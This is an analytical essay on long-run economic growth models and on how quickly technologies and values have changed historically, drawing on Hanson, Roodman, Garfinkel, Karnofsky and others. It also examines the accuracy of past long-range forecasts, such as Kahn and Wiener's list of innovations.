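Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that growth has mostly been steady and has sped up in a few large jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he modelled two million years of world output and found three growth modes, which are long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. The estimates here are from the May 2000 version of the paper, which he first wrote in 1998.

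| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 | 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | more than 9.2 | more than 590 |

Hunting lasted two million years and farming less than seven thousand, but each multiplied output by a few hundred before the next mode of growth took over. The economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each new mode than in the one before. On this view, a mode ends after a certain amount of growth, however many years that takes. The two centuries since the industrial revolution contain about as many doublings of output as the much longer farming era.

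A new growth mode can start long before it is visible in total output. Suppose an economy grows at 0.1% a year, except for a new sector, a thousandth of the total, that grows at 5%. After fifty years the whole economy is growing at only 0.15%, and after a hundred years at 0.6%. Some 45 years later the new sector is half the economy, and total growth is about 2.5% a year. Hanson looked for a process that was growing at the new mode's rate before the economy was, and he suggests science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

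The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time given for industry. That would take growth of nearly 12% a year. The figure comes from Hanson's preferred equation, in which the old and new modes support each other during a change, so the change can be slow. The equation fits the modern data best if industry is still taking over, with faster growth to come. Its count of doublings for industry starts from the output that farming alone would have reached by now. When Hanson simply added the modes together, he needed four of them, including one that began in 1730 with a doubling time of 58 years and one that began in 1903 with a doubling time of 15 years.

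Growth since then has not followed his preferred version, in which output doubles every 6.3 years. World output took about nineteen years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than in either version. The regularity he found also comes from only three changes of mode. Two are in human history, and he gets the third by counting the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an earlier mode. From these he extrapolates to a possible next mode with a doubling time of a few weeks, though he says the data only weakly suggest this.

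### Roodman's model of accelerating growth

Other economists think growth has sped up all along, because a larger economy can grow faster. In a paper of 1993, Michael Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, and that better ideas let the world feed more people. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied this reasoning to output and added an account of chance. Leaving chance out, his equation is roughly

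growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. Using data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

Whenever B is above zero, the equation takes output to infinity at a finite date. The easiest case is B = 1, where every doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5. The total can never exceed 200 years, but it contains infinitely many doublings. With B at 0.55 each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, and those times also add up to a finite total. In symbols, where T is the date of infinity and t is the present date,

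y = [s × B × (T − t)]^(−1/B)

As t approaches T, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero. Because the power is negative, output rises without limit.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used an equation of this form to predict that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, though they were evidently joking about the date. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then began to fall. The predicted date is now a month away, and the world has a little over eight billion people.

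Roodman included chance in his model of economic growth, hoping it would make infinite output less certain. He simulated thousands of alternative histories, each starting with the world of 10,000 BCE and subject to random good and bad luck. In one, the economy took off before 3000 BCE, while in others it had still not taken off by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, which is a good fit. But when he started the simulations from 2019, output became infinite within the century in nearly all of them, and by 2047 in half.

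He also found that standard economics leads to much the same equation. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, which produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three doubles output, like adding a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, since both copies can use the same idea. Output is now four units, so people can invest four times as much. In the next generation they add four units to each input instead of one, which raises each input from two to six. Tripling labour, capital and education triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, to 36 units. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology, the main source of growth in their models, improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the models. That assumption makes growth in the models steady.

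Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that his equation stops working somewhere, as Newton's equations do near the speed of light. For instance, the equation assumes that new technologies spread at once, but they take time. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

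The best evidence against smooth acceleration comes from his own test. He fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time using all the earlier data, and growth was again higher than in nearly all the simulations. This suggests the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the equation predicts. Since 1990, growth has been lower than in most of the simulations.

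### Garfinkel's critique of the early data

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, doubts that anyone can tell whether growth was speeding up before the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found no clear acceleration in archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates. He accepts that growth rose greatly in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks this may have happened only once. If so, the rise does not continue an older trend and gives less reason to expect another such rise.

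In the discussion below his essay, Garfinkel reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population data up to 1700. He estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. Roodman replied that the essay had mostly tested whether B equals 1, the value Kremer had found, although any value above zero is enough for runaway growth. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but Garfinkel's range includes zero, so the data before 1700, taken alone, are also consistent with no acceleration.

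Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the same discussion. If world population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. The usual estimates give only a fiftyfold rise over that earlier period, from four million people to around 200 million, so growth must have sped up.

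The argument depends on how many people were alive in the year 1. Christiano accepts that the estimate could be badly wrong, and that if population only doubled between then and 1500, growth at the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have produced a hundredfold rise. That is close enough to the estimated fiftyfold rise to leave little sign of acceleration. The population estimate for the year 1 has a 75% margin of error, so the figures can't show whether growth accelerated.

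Christiano and Garfinkel also disagree about what to believe when the data are poor. Christiano prefers a single equation with few adjustable numbers, because a model with enough separate periods can fit almost any history. Garfinkel gives more weight to how differently people lived in foraging, farming and industrial societies. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital. Farmers could, but they depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, most of them could not read, and none had organised research. He finds it plausible that industrial economies can grow faster because so many of these conditions changed within a few centuries. Christiano replied that if many separate causes matter, they should change at different times and growth should rise gradually, unless something made them change together. Garfinkel admits that historians' explanations of what made them change together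 are never quite satisfying.

Roodman thinks growth may well have risen in episodes, and he takes seriously the possibility that there will be no more of them.

### Steady and slowing growth

Data from the last two centuries are far better, and they fit continuous acceleration poorly. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even though the economy became vastly larger. With output reaching infinity in 2047, his equation implies world economic growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% by 2026. Actual growth since 2019 has been roughly 3% a year.

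Economists have trouble explaining why growth should stay at its current rate. In many models, growth is steady only if the parameter B is exactly zero. It speeds up if B is slightly above zero and slows down if B is slightly below. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) points out that models of this type usually need such an exact balance, and that evidence from individual firms and industries doesn't support it. He proposes a model in which inventors introduce the same number of new goods each year, rather than a growing number.

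*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions whether growth at the frontier has been exponential. It finds that in many countries and periods, productivity (how much an economy gets out of given amounts of labour and capital) rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If productivity stands at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% in the year after it reaches 200. An earlier paper on the distant past, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that the yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If Philippon is right, productivity growth will keep falling in percentage terms until something raises the yearly amount again.

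World economic growth fell from 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 3.4% between 1973 and 2019. Part of the earlier boom was recovery from war. Much of the growth since has come from poorer countries, above all China, adopting methods that richer countries already used, and that kind of growth can't continue once they have caught up. Researchers have also found that it takes more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress, for example in making computer chips faster.

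If acceleration depends on how much the economy has grown, the evidence for it should be measured in doublings of output rather than in years. World output doubled more than twice between 1973 and 2019, but by Maddison's figures it grew by only about 15% in the first millennium. The slowdown of the last half-century is therefore stronger evidence against continuous acceleration than a thousand years of ancient stagnation. In 2020 Christiano still thought growth would more likely than not speed up again eventually, but he agreed that decades of slower growth made stagnation more probable.

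Falling population growth is a more serious problem for the theory, because Kremer's account depends on higher output leading to more people, who have more ideas. In most countries today, richer people have fewer children. The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink. The economist Charles Jones has shown that if new ideas depend on the number of people looking for them, a shrinking population can end growth in living standards. For the old feedback to continue, higher output would have to lead to more research without population growth. A larger share of people working as researchers could make that happen for a while, and machines that do research could do so for longer.

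Continuous acceleration therefore looks doubtful as a description of the past two centuries and unproven for earlier times. But the growth rate has still changed enormously. Garfinkel, Hanson and Roodman all accept that growth today is many times faster than in 1700, and nobody in their debate defends a constant rate over the long run. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky considers what would follow if Garfinkel is right. He says his own case for a possible growth explosion this century would be somewhat weaker but would still stand, because separate growth modes raise the question of whether there could be another.

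That seems right, though two past changes are too few to show how likely a third is. A forecaster who has only this record should assign probability to a wider range of growth rates than the last fifty years suggest, including rates above today's and rates well below it.

### Karnofsky's limit on present growth

Karnofsky makes the same argument as MacAskill against permanent growth at today's rate, but uses a shorter period and a larger region of space. In his 2021 essay "This Can't Go On", he calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could have travelled beyond it by then. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

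Economic output measures value, so it can grow without using more material, as when someone makes a better film or medicine. This weakens the link between growth and physical resources. But for growth to continue, people would eventually need to get more value from each atom they could reach than the whole world now produces, and keep doubling that value every 35 years. It is hard to imagine what goods or services could be worth that much.

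The limit is a factor of 10⁷⁰ away, or about 233 doublings. World output has doubled only fifteen or sixteen times since 10,000 BCE. Another 233 doublings would take about 160,000 years at 0.1% a year, the growth rate of the farming era, and about 600 years at 30% a year.

Like MacAskill's calculation, this one doesn't show when 2% growth will end, or whether growth will slow down, speed up first or end in a collapse. If the end of 2% growth were equally likely to come in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it coming in this one would be just over 1%. The real chance could be much higher, since growth may stop for many reasons long before people run out of atoms, but showing that it is higher would require other evidence.

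Karnofsky uses the calculation mainly to answer people who treat steady growth as the normal state of the world. Growth this fast is recent and can't last, so expecting it to change doesn't mean predicting a break with all of history. This is a fair answer to people who think steady growth needs no explanation. But an economist might expect roughly 2% growth until 2100 because she has studied education, investment and birth rates. She isn't claiming that growth will last forever, so the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy gives her no reason to change her forecast.

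### Morris's reading of deep history

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, also expects the present pattern to end, but he bases this on the rise and fall of civilisations. In *Why the West Rules – For Now* (2010), he scored societies since the last ice age on their energy use, the size of their cities, their ability to handle information, and their capacity for war. The Roman Empire reached about 43 points and Song China nearly as many around 1100, before both scores fell. Morris thinks this was about the highest score a society could reach using energy from plants and animals. Fossil fuels removed that limit, and by 2000 the West had reached about 900 points. Extending the trends of the twentieth century takes the score past 5,000 soon after 2100.

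Morris expects either a catastrophe, most likely a nuclear war, or a transformation of humanity itself, in which machine intelligence would play a large part. He dismisses the possibility that people like us will go on living in a richer version of today's world. As a boy he noticed that the starship crew in *Star Trek* had the same social roles as people in 1960s Los Angeles, where the programme was made. He thinks a society able to travel between the stars would surely have changed in other ways too.

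His long view also shows how often growth has stopped. At Sungir, north-east of Moscow, archaeologists found people buried more than 30,000 years ago in clothes covered with thousands of handmade beads, wealth one would expect in the grave of a much later chief. Such wealth then disappears from the record there. Around 1200 BCE, states collapsed across the eastern Mediterranean, and the region took centuries to recover. Morris thinks later societies have generally risen higher than earlier ones, and recovered faster, because no collapse has reached the whole planet, so there were always people outside it. A single connected world economy may not have that protection.

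Morris is too quick to rule out a slow levelling-off. He believes the apparent slowdown in rich countries is misleading, because technologies now in development have yet to affect growth. That is a prediction about those technologies, and the history of ancient empires can't support it. A first-century Roman who extended the gains of the previous few hundred years would have expected steady improvement, but by Morris's own scores the West did not return to Rome's level until around 1700.

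## How fast technologies and values have changed

World output reflects many separate changes, some far faster than others. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used it to destroy two cities. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s but didn't get half their power from electricity until about 1919. A forecaster has to estimate when a technology will work, how soon people will adopt it and how much difference it will make, and can get any one of these right and the others wrong.

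### Electric motors in factories

Electric motors probably first drove factory machines in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. David was writing when economists wondered why computers had not raised productivity, and he thought an observer in 1900 could have been just as disappointed by electricity.

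The way the old factories worked, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes, helps explain the delay. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even if workers were using only a few machines. If the engine broke down, everything stopped. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which workers used them.

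At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. One Connecticut textile mill ran 1,200 looms from a single motor, still using all the old shafts and belts. From the late 1890s, engineers began to divide the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. They could remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work only once every machine had its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) lists the savings: factories could have one storey and lighter walls, materials could move through them without doubling back, and managers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

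Owners had little reason to pull down a working factory to get these savings, so the big gains came late. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

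*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) follows individual factories in North Carolina. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Water-powered mills switched more slowly than steam-powered ones, probably because their owners had already paid for the dams and wheels. Corporations switched more readily than partnerships and single owners, who may have found it harder to raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid was still small. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not. Well-run factories may have electrified first, which would make the effect of electricity look larger than it was, but Damron reduced this problem by comparing each cotton mill with itself in earlier years.

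Electricity was only one cause of the 1920s productivity surge. Damron cites estimates that attribute between a quarter and a half of it to electrification. David and Wright also give weight to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped make industrial labour 50 to 70% more expensive, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise their factories. Even an engineer who understood electric motors perfectly could not have predicted in 1900 when productivity would take off, because the timing also depended on the First World War and later US immigration laws.

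### Adoption lags around the world

A technology's adoption lag is the time between its invention and its use in a given place. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. They inferred when each technology arrived from how quickly its use was growing, because use rises steeply at first and more slowly later. They estimated that steamships and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, or 25 years after an American steamboat patent of 1788. The lag was 80 years in Argentina (1868), 113 in Japan (1901) and 171 in Nigeria (1959).

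The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption, across all the technologies and countries, was 47 years (45 in the final version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn 2010), and half the lags were shorter than 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than fifteen years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Lags were shrinking at almost the same pace before 1950 as after it, so the change began long before computers.

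These estimates are rough. In almost a third of cases, the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, and the economists dropped those results. They also point out that the lags cannot shrink forever. A lag of 15 years that falls by 4.3 years per decade reaches zero after 35 years. So it would be a mistake to assume that new technologies will always take 45 years to spread, or to extend the downward trend very far.

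Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable ones, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*. They found that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of that fall may be an illusion, because no country can yet have waited 50 years for something invented in 2005, and the countries that will adopt it last are not yet in the data. Studies like these also choose technologies that became important, so their averages leave out the many inventions that never spread.

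A technology can arrive in a country without making much difference there. A country with one telephone exchange counts as having adopted the telephone, even if hardly anyone can make a call. Fink and his co-authors estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (2013) found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but fell further behind in how much they used them. Someone in 1900 who correctly predicted that inventions would reach poor countries ever sooner could easily have concluded that incomes would converge, but the gap widened.

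### The atomic bomb

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found signs of nuclear fission. Within weeks, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped another on Hiroshima on 6 August.

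The atomic bomb had a single customer, the wartime US government, which feared Germany would build one first. It spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people at the peak, and simultaneously tried several ways of making the explosive material rather than waiting to learn which was best. Nobody had to win over millions of buyers or wait for old equipment to wear out.

In the LessWrong discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, contributors disagree about how much of the speed was due to physics. One thinks people wrongly attribute it all to the energy that fission releases and forget how much of the work was producing uranium and plutonium on a large scale. Another objects that people who look for such patterns choose the period and the measure that suit their story. The project's accounts support the point about production, since more than four-fifths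 of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the material. But the physics explains why the result was so extreme, because a larger factory for conventional explosives would only have made more of them.

Nuclear weapons spread to other countries much more slowly than the United States had developed them. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen or twenty countries might have them by 1975. Only nine do today, partly because of a treaty to limit their spread. No country has used one in war since 1945.

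### Motor vehicles and horses

Horses disappeared quickly from city streets, first from streetcar lines and then from other traffic. Horses and mules pulled the cars on about 70% of street railway track in the United States in 1890 and about 1% in 1902, when nearly all the rest was electric. London had one licensed motor cab and more than 11,000 horse-drawn ones in 1903, but by 1910 most of its cabs were motorized. In New York, traffic counts first showed more motor vehicles than horses in 1912. The city had about 128,000 horses in 1910 and 56,000 in 1920. Americans registered 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900, about 470,000 in 1910 and more than nine million in 1920.

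A delivery company could replace a horse and cart with a lorry without rebuilding its warehouse or changing its routes, and the lorry could use the existing streets. Horses also wore out much sooner than factories. Many worked in the city for only a few years, so an owner could buy a lorry when a horse needed replacing. Horses had to be fed even on days they didn't work. Meanwhile, Henry Ford cut the price of his cheapest Model T from over $800 in 1908 to under $300 in the mid-1920s.

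On American farms, animals supplied more power than tractors until about 1945. Early tractors were heavy and could not easily work between rows of growing crops, and farmers could grow their own horse feed. A forecaster in 1910 who expected engines to replace horses would have been right about both New York and the farms. But if she had based her timing on New York, her forecast for farms would have been about thirty years too early.

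The car's larger effects took longer still. Families could move to distant suburbs only after builders had put up houses and governments had built roads, and Congress did not fund the interstate highway network until 1956.

### Changes that stopped

Ordinary airliners stopped getting faster around 1970, and people have even stopped using abilities they already had. Between December 1968 and December 1972, the United States sent 24 people to the Moon, and 12 walked on it. After that, nobody left low Earth orbit for more than fifty years. The rockets had worked, but the programme's main purpose was to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, which it did in 1969. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975.

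Nuclear power stalled in some countries and grew rapidly in others. France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from about 8% in 1973 to about 75% in 1990. It had little oil or coal of its own, and one state-owned company built many reactors to a few standard designs. In the United States, utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for almost thirty years. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, construction costs had risen steeply, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 strengthened opposition. Italy shut down its last reactors in 1990 and Germany in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to about 9%.

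An engineer in 1970 could have known everything about reactors and still failed to predict that nuclear power would stall, because the outcome depended on costs, voters and the price of other fuels. Those conditions can change again, and China is building reactors quickly. A forecaster who assumes that nuclear power has permanently stalled needs a reason to think the causes will last.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

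People remember the cases so far because they were unusually fast or slow. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress more systematically in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2019). It collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, many from acquaintances and from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, then studied 21 cases and 38 related trends.

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose the record for the longest bridge has been growing by 5 metres a year, and a new bridge beats it by 600 metres. At the old rate, that would have taken 120 years. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of earlier progress, and large if it was worth at least 100. It called a jump robust if the researchers judged that progress had clearly departed from the earlier trend. They could not always tell when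 the data were sparse.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 20 of the 38 trends had at least one moderate or large jump, and 15 had a large one. There were 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large, but only ten events caused large, robust jumps. These events include the first nuclear weapons, the George Washington Bridge of 1931, whose main span was almost twice as long as the previous record, and the 1987 discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than any before it.

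AI Impacts (2015) found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it studied, but it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so that rate is at best a loose upper bound for similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, another LessWrong post, counts 12 "big" jumps in a separate list of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts's stricter test, which lowers the rate to 8%. Both counts depend on personal judgement, but in both, such jumps are uncommon rather than extremely rare.

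Measuring jumps in years also makes them look largest where earlier progress was slowest. AI Impacts found that the atomic bomb equaled about seven thousand years of previous progress in explosive power per kilogram, but it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. A large jump can also have little practical effect. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was so much bigger than earlier ships that nobody built a larger one for about forty years. It lost money carrying passengers and was most useful for laying the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866, which is also on the list of ten and cut the time to send a message between Europe and America from more than a week to minutes.

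### The abolition of slavery

MacAskill thinks that values depend more on chance than technology does. He told Patel that if only one of a thousand societies is growing, it will eventually make up almost the whole world economy, so useful technologies tend to spread eventually. He thinks few modern inventions would have come more than a few decades later if their inventors had never lived. Moral change, he thinks, has no equally strong force behind it, and his main example is the abolition of slavery.

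Twelve men founded a committee in London in 1787 to campaign against the slave trade, when Britain was the leading slave-trading nation. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks why a successful campaign arose there and then. Enslaved people had resisted throughout history, so he thinks their resistance alone cannot explain why people who benefited from slavery turned against it then. He gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers, including Benjamin Lay, whose neighbours thought him eccentric. MacAskill also argues that economics did not force Britain to act, since the plantations were still profitable and Parliament paid slaveowners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. If a few activists made the difference, slavery might have lasted much longer without them,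 and might even be legal in rich countries today.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that this account leaves out much of what ended slavery. It barely mentions the Haitian revolution, in which enslaved people defeated their masters and the armies sent against them, and he does not recall any mention of the American Civil War. He adds that some cultures did without slavery and that earlier thinkers had opposed it. These are serious gaps, but they don't show that abolition was inevitable. If abolition depended on wars and revolts, it depended on events that could have gone the other way. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848.

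An economic explanation would weaken MacAskill's argument more. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abandoned slavery when it stopped serving the interests of British capitalism. If he was right, abolition would probably have come without the Quakers. *What We Owe the Past*, an essay in Logos, criticises MacAskill for dismissing Williams without a proper discussion. It also objects that he cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn called his own findings consistent with a strong version of the "Williams thesis". But that term also covers Williams's separate claim that slavery helped to pay for British industrialisation, and Blackburn was probably referring to that claim, since his book ends in 1800, before abolition. On abolition itself, later historians, above all Seymour Drescher, have found that the slave economy was still growing when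 Parliament banned the slave trade.

In his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), the philosopher Michael Plant finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened without its early campaigners. Many people had similar ideas at about the same time in the movements for the rights of women, gay people and animals, so he thinks one group of activists usually brings change forward by decades. This is the best reason to doubt MacAskill's boldest claim, but the later movements are not independent evidence, because many of their leaders learned from the abolitionists or had been abolitionists themselves. Plant adds that even if the early campaigners had brought abolition forward by 300 years, that would be a short time on MacAskill's scale of a million years.

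If abolition could have come 300 years later, nobody in 1780 could have known whether slavery would be legal in 2026. Even a fifty-year delay would have kept many people enslaved for their whole lives. Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery only in 1981. Practice also lagged behind the law, and the International Labour Organization estimates that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

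### Opinion on same-sex marriage

Public opinion can change within a few years. In 1996, 27% of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. Support rose to 53% in 2011, 60% in 2015, when the Supreme Court legalised them nationwide, and 71% in 2022 and 2023. Approval of marriage between black and white people rose more slowly, from 4% in 1958 to just under half in 1991, more than twenty years after the Supreme Court struck down the laws against it.

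Younger people were more likely to support same-sex marriage, but generations replace each other too slowly to explain such a change. Suppose three in ten of the adults in 2011 had joined the adult population since 1996, and 70% of them supported same-sex marriage. If nobody else had changed their mind, support would have reached only about 40%. Millions of people must have changed their minds, probably in part because more of them knew that a friend or relative was gay. It probably also helped that the reform took no property from its opponents, whereas abolition took away much of the slaveowners' wealth.

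A forecaster in 1996 who assumed that support for same-sex marriage would stay the same would have been badly wrong by 2011. A forecaster in 2011 who extended the trend of the previous fifteen years would have expected about 80% support by 2026, but support stopped rising in 2022 and had slipped to 68% by 2025. Legalization made a great difference to the couples it allowed to marry, but they are only about 1% of the country's married couples, so anyone who expected it to transform marriage for everyone else was also wrong.

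### Invention, adoption and effect

Money and urgency can speed up invention if people already know roughly what to build. By 1940 physicists could calculate that a fission bomb was possible, so a government could pay to try several methods of making one at once. Funding could not have produced a bomb in 1930 because nobody knew about fission yet.

How quickly people adopt a technology depends largely on what they already own and how many of them have to agree. Working horses had to be replaced every few years, while factories lasted decades, so horse owners had an earlier chance to switch to something new. A single government could decide to build a nuclear bomb, but an American nuclear reactor needed a utility to order it, lenders to finance it and regulators to approve it. Values also spread faster when people don't have to give up much to accept them.

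The size of a technology's effect depends on how intensively people use it and whether they reorganise their work around it, so its early results are poor evidence of its final importance. Someone looking at productivity figures in 1915 could have concluded that electric motors mattered little, because the motors were being used in factories built for steam. But not every disappointing technology eventually succeeds, and the *Great Eastern* never did as a passenger ship.

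These causes differ enough that a forecast of one speed is little help in predicting the others. A physicist in 1939 who expected an atomic bomb within ten years would have been right, but he would have been wrong to expect dozens of countries to own one by 1980. An engineer in 1900 who expected most factories to run on electricity by 1920 would also have been right, but she would have been wrong to expect productivity to rise as quickly.

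## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Nobody has found a record to support the popular story that Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office, announced in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. In his report for that year, he described a rise in the number of patents and quoted President McKinley on how much the country's prosperity depended on invention. There is also no record of Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saying in 1943 that the world might need five computers, although many books credit him with it. The quote most likely comes from a shareholders' meeting in 1953, when Watson's son reported that the company had expected orders for five of a new machine and got orders for eighteen.

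People tell these stories to show that experts expect too little change. If the end-of-history fallacy is common among forecasters, most forecasts from decades ago should have predicted too little change. Famous quotations, even genuine ones, can't show whether they did, because a writer can choose quotations to support either view. The physicist Ernest Rutherford did say in 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking moonshine, and Fermi's team had a reactor running nine years later. But Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted too much change in 1954 when he told an audience that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter.

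Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few selected examples. Believers list old forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics list ones that failed badly. Neither group says how many forecasts it left out. If a thousand engineers made predictions in 1900 and 950 of them were roughly right, a collector could still fill a book with the other fifty. Correct forecasts that little would change, such as a 1970 forecast that airliners would get no faster, are especially easy to forget because no event reminds anyone of them.

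### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

A researcher can avoid this selection problem by choosing a source before knowing how accurate it is, then scoring every forecast in it. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) did this for *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

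Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast independently. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst ratings to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and a cheap defence against ballistic missiles.

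About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with a far smaller share in other fields. Computer makers cut the cost of a calculation at a fairly steady rate throughout the period, so a forecaster who extended that trend got good results. Kahn and Wiener had no similar trend to support their forecast of human hibernation.

The two men were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. That statement is ambiguous, but they also described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that this means probabilities from about 17% (odds of one to five) to about 83% (odds of five to one). He concludes that if the second list was less likely than the first, they must have given everything on the first list a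 probability above 83%.

So most of Kahn and Wiener's mistakes were predictions of changes that didn't happen, the opposite of the end-of-history fallacy. But a list of expected inventions can hardly contain any other kind of mistake, and Albright's judges wouldn't have marked them down for leaving out something important. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Futurism's Track Record* thinks omissions are more embarrassing than false predictions, and mentions home computers, the web, antibiotics and the fall of the Soviet Union.

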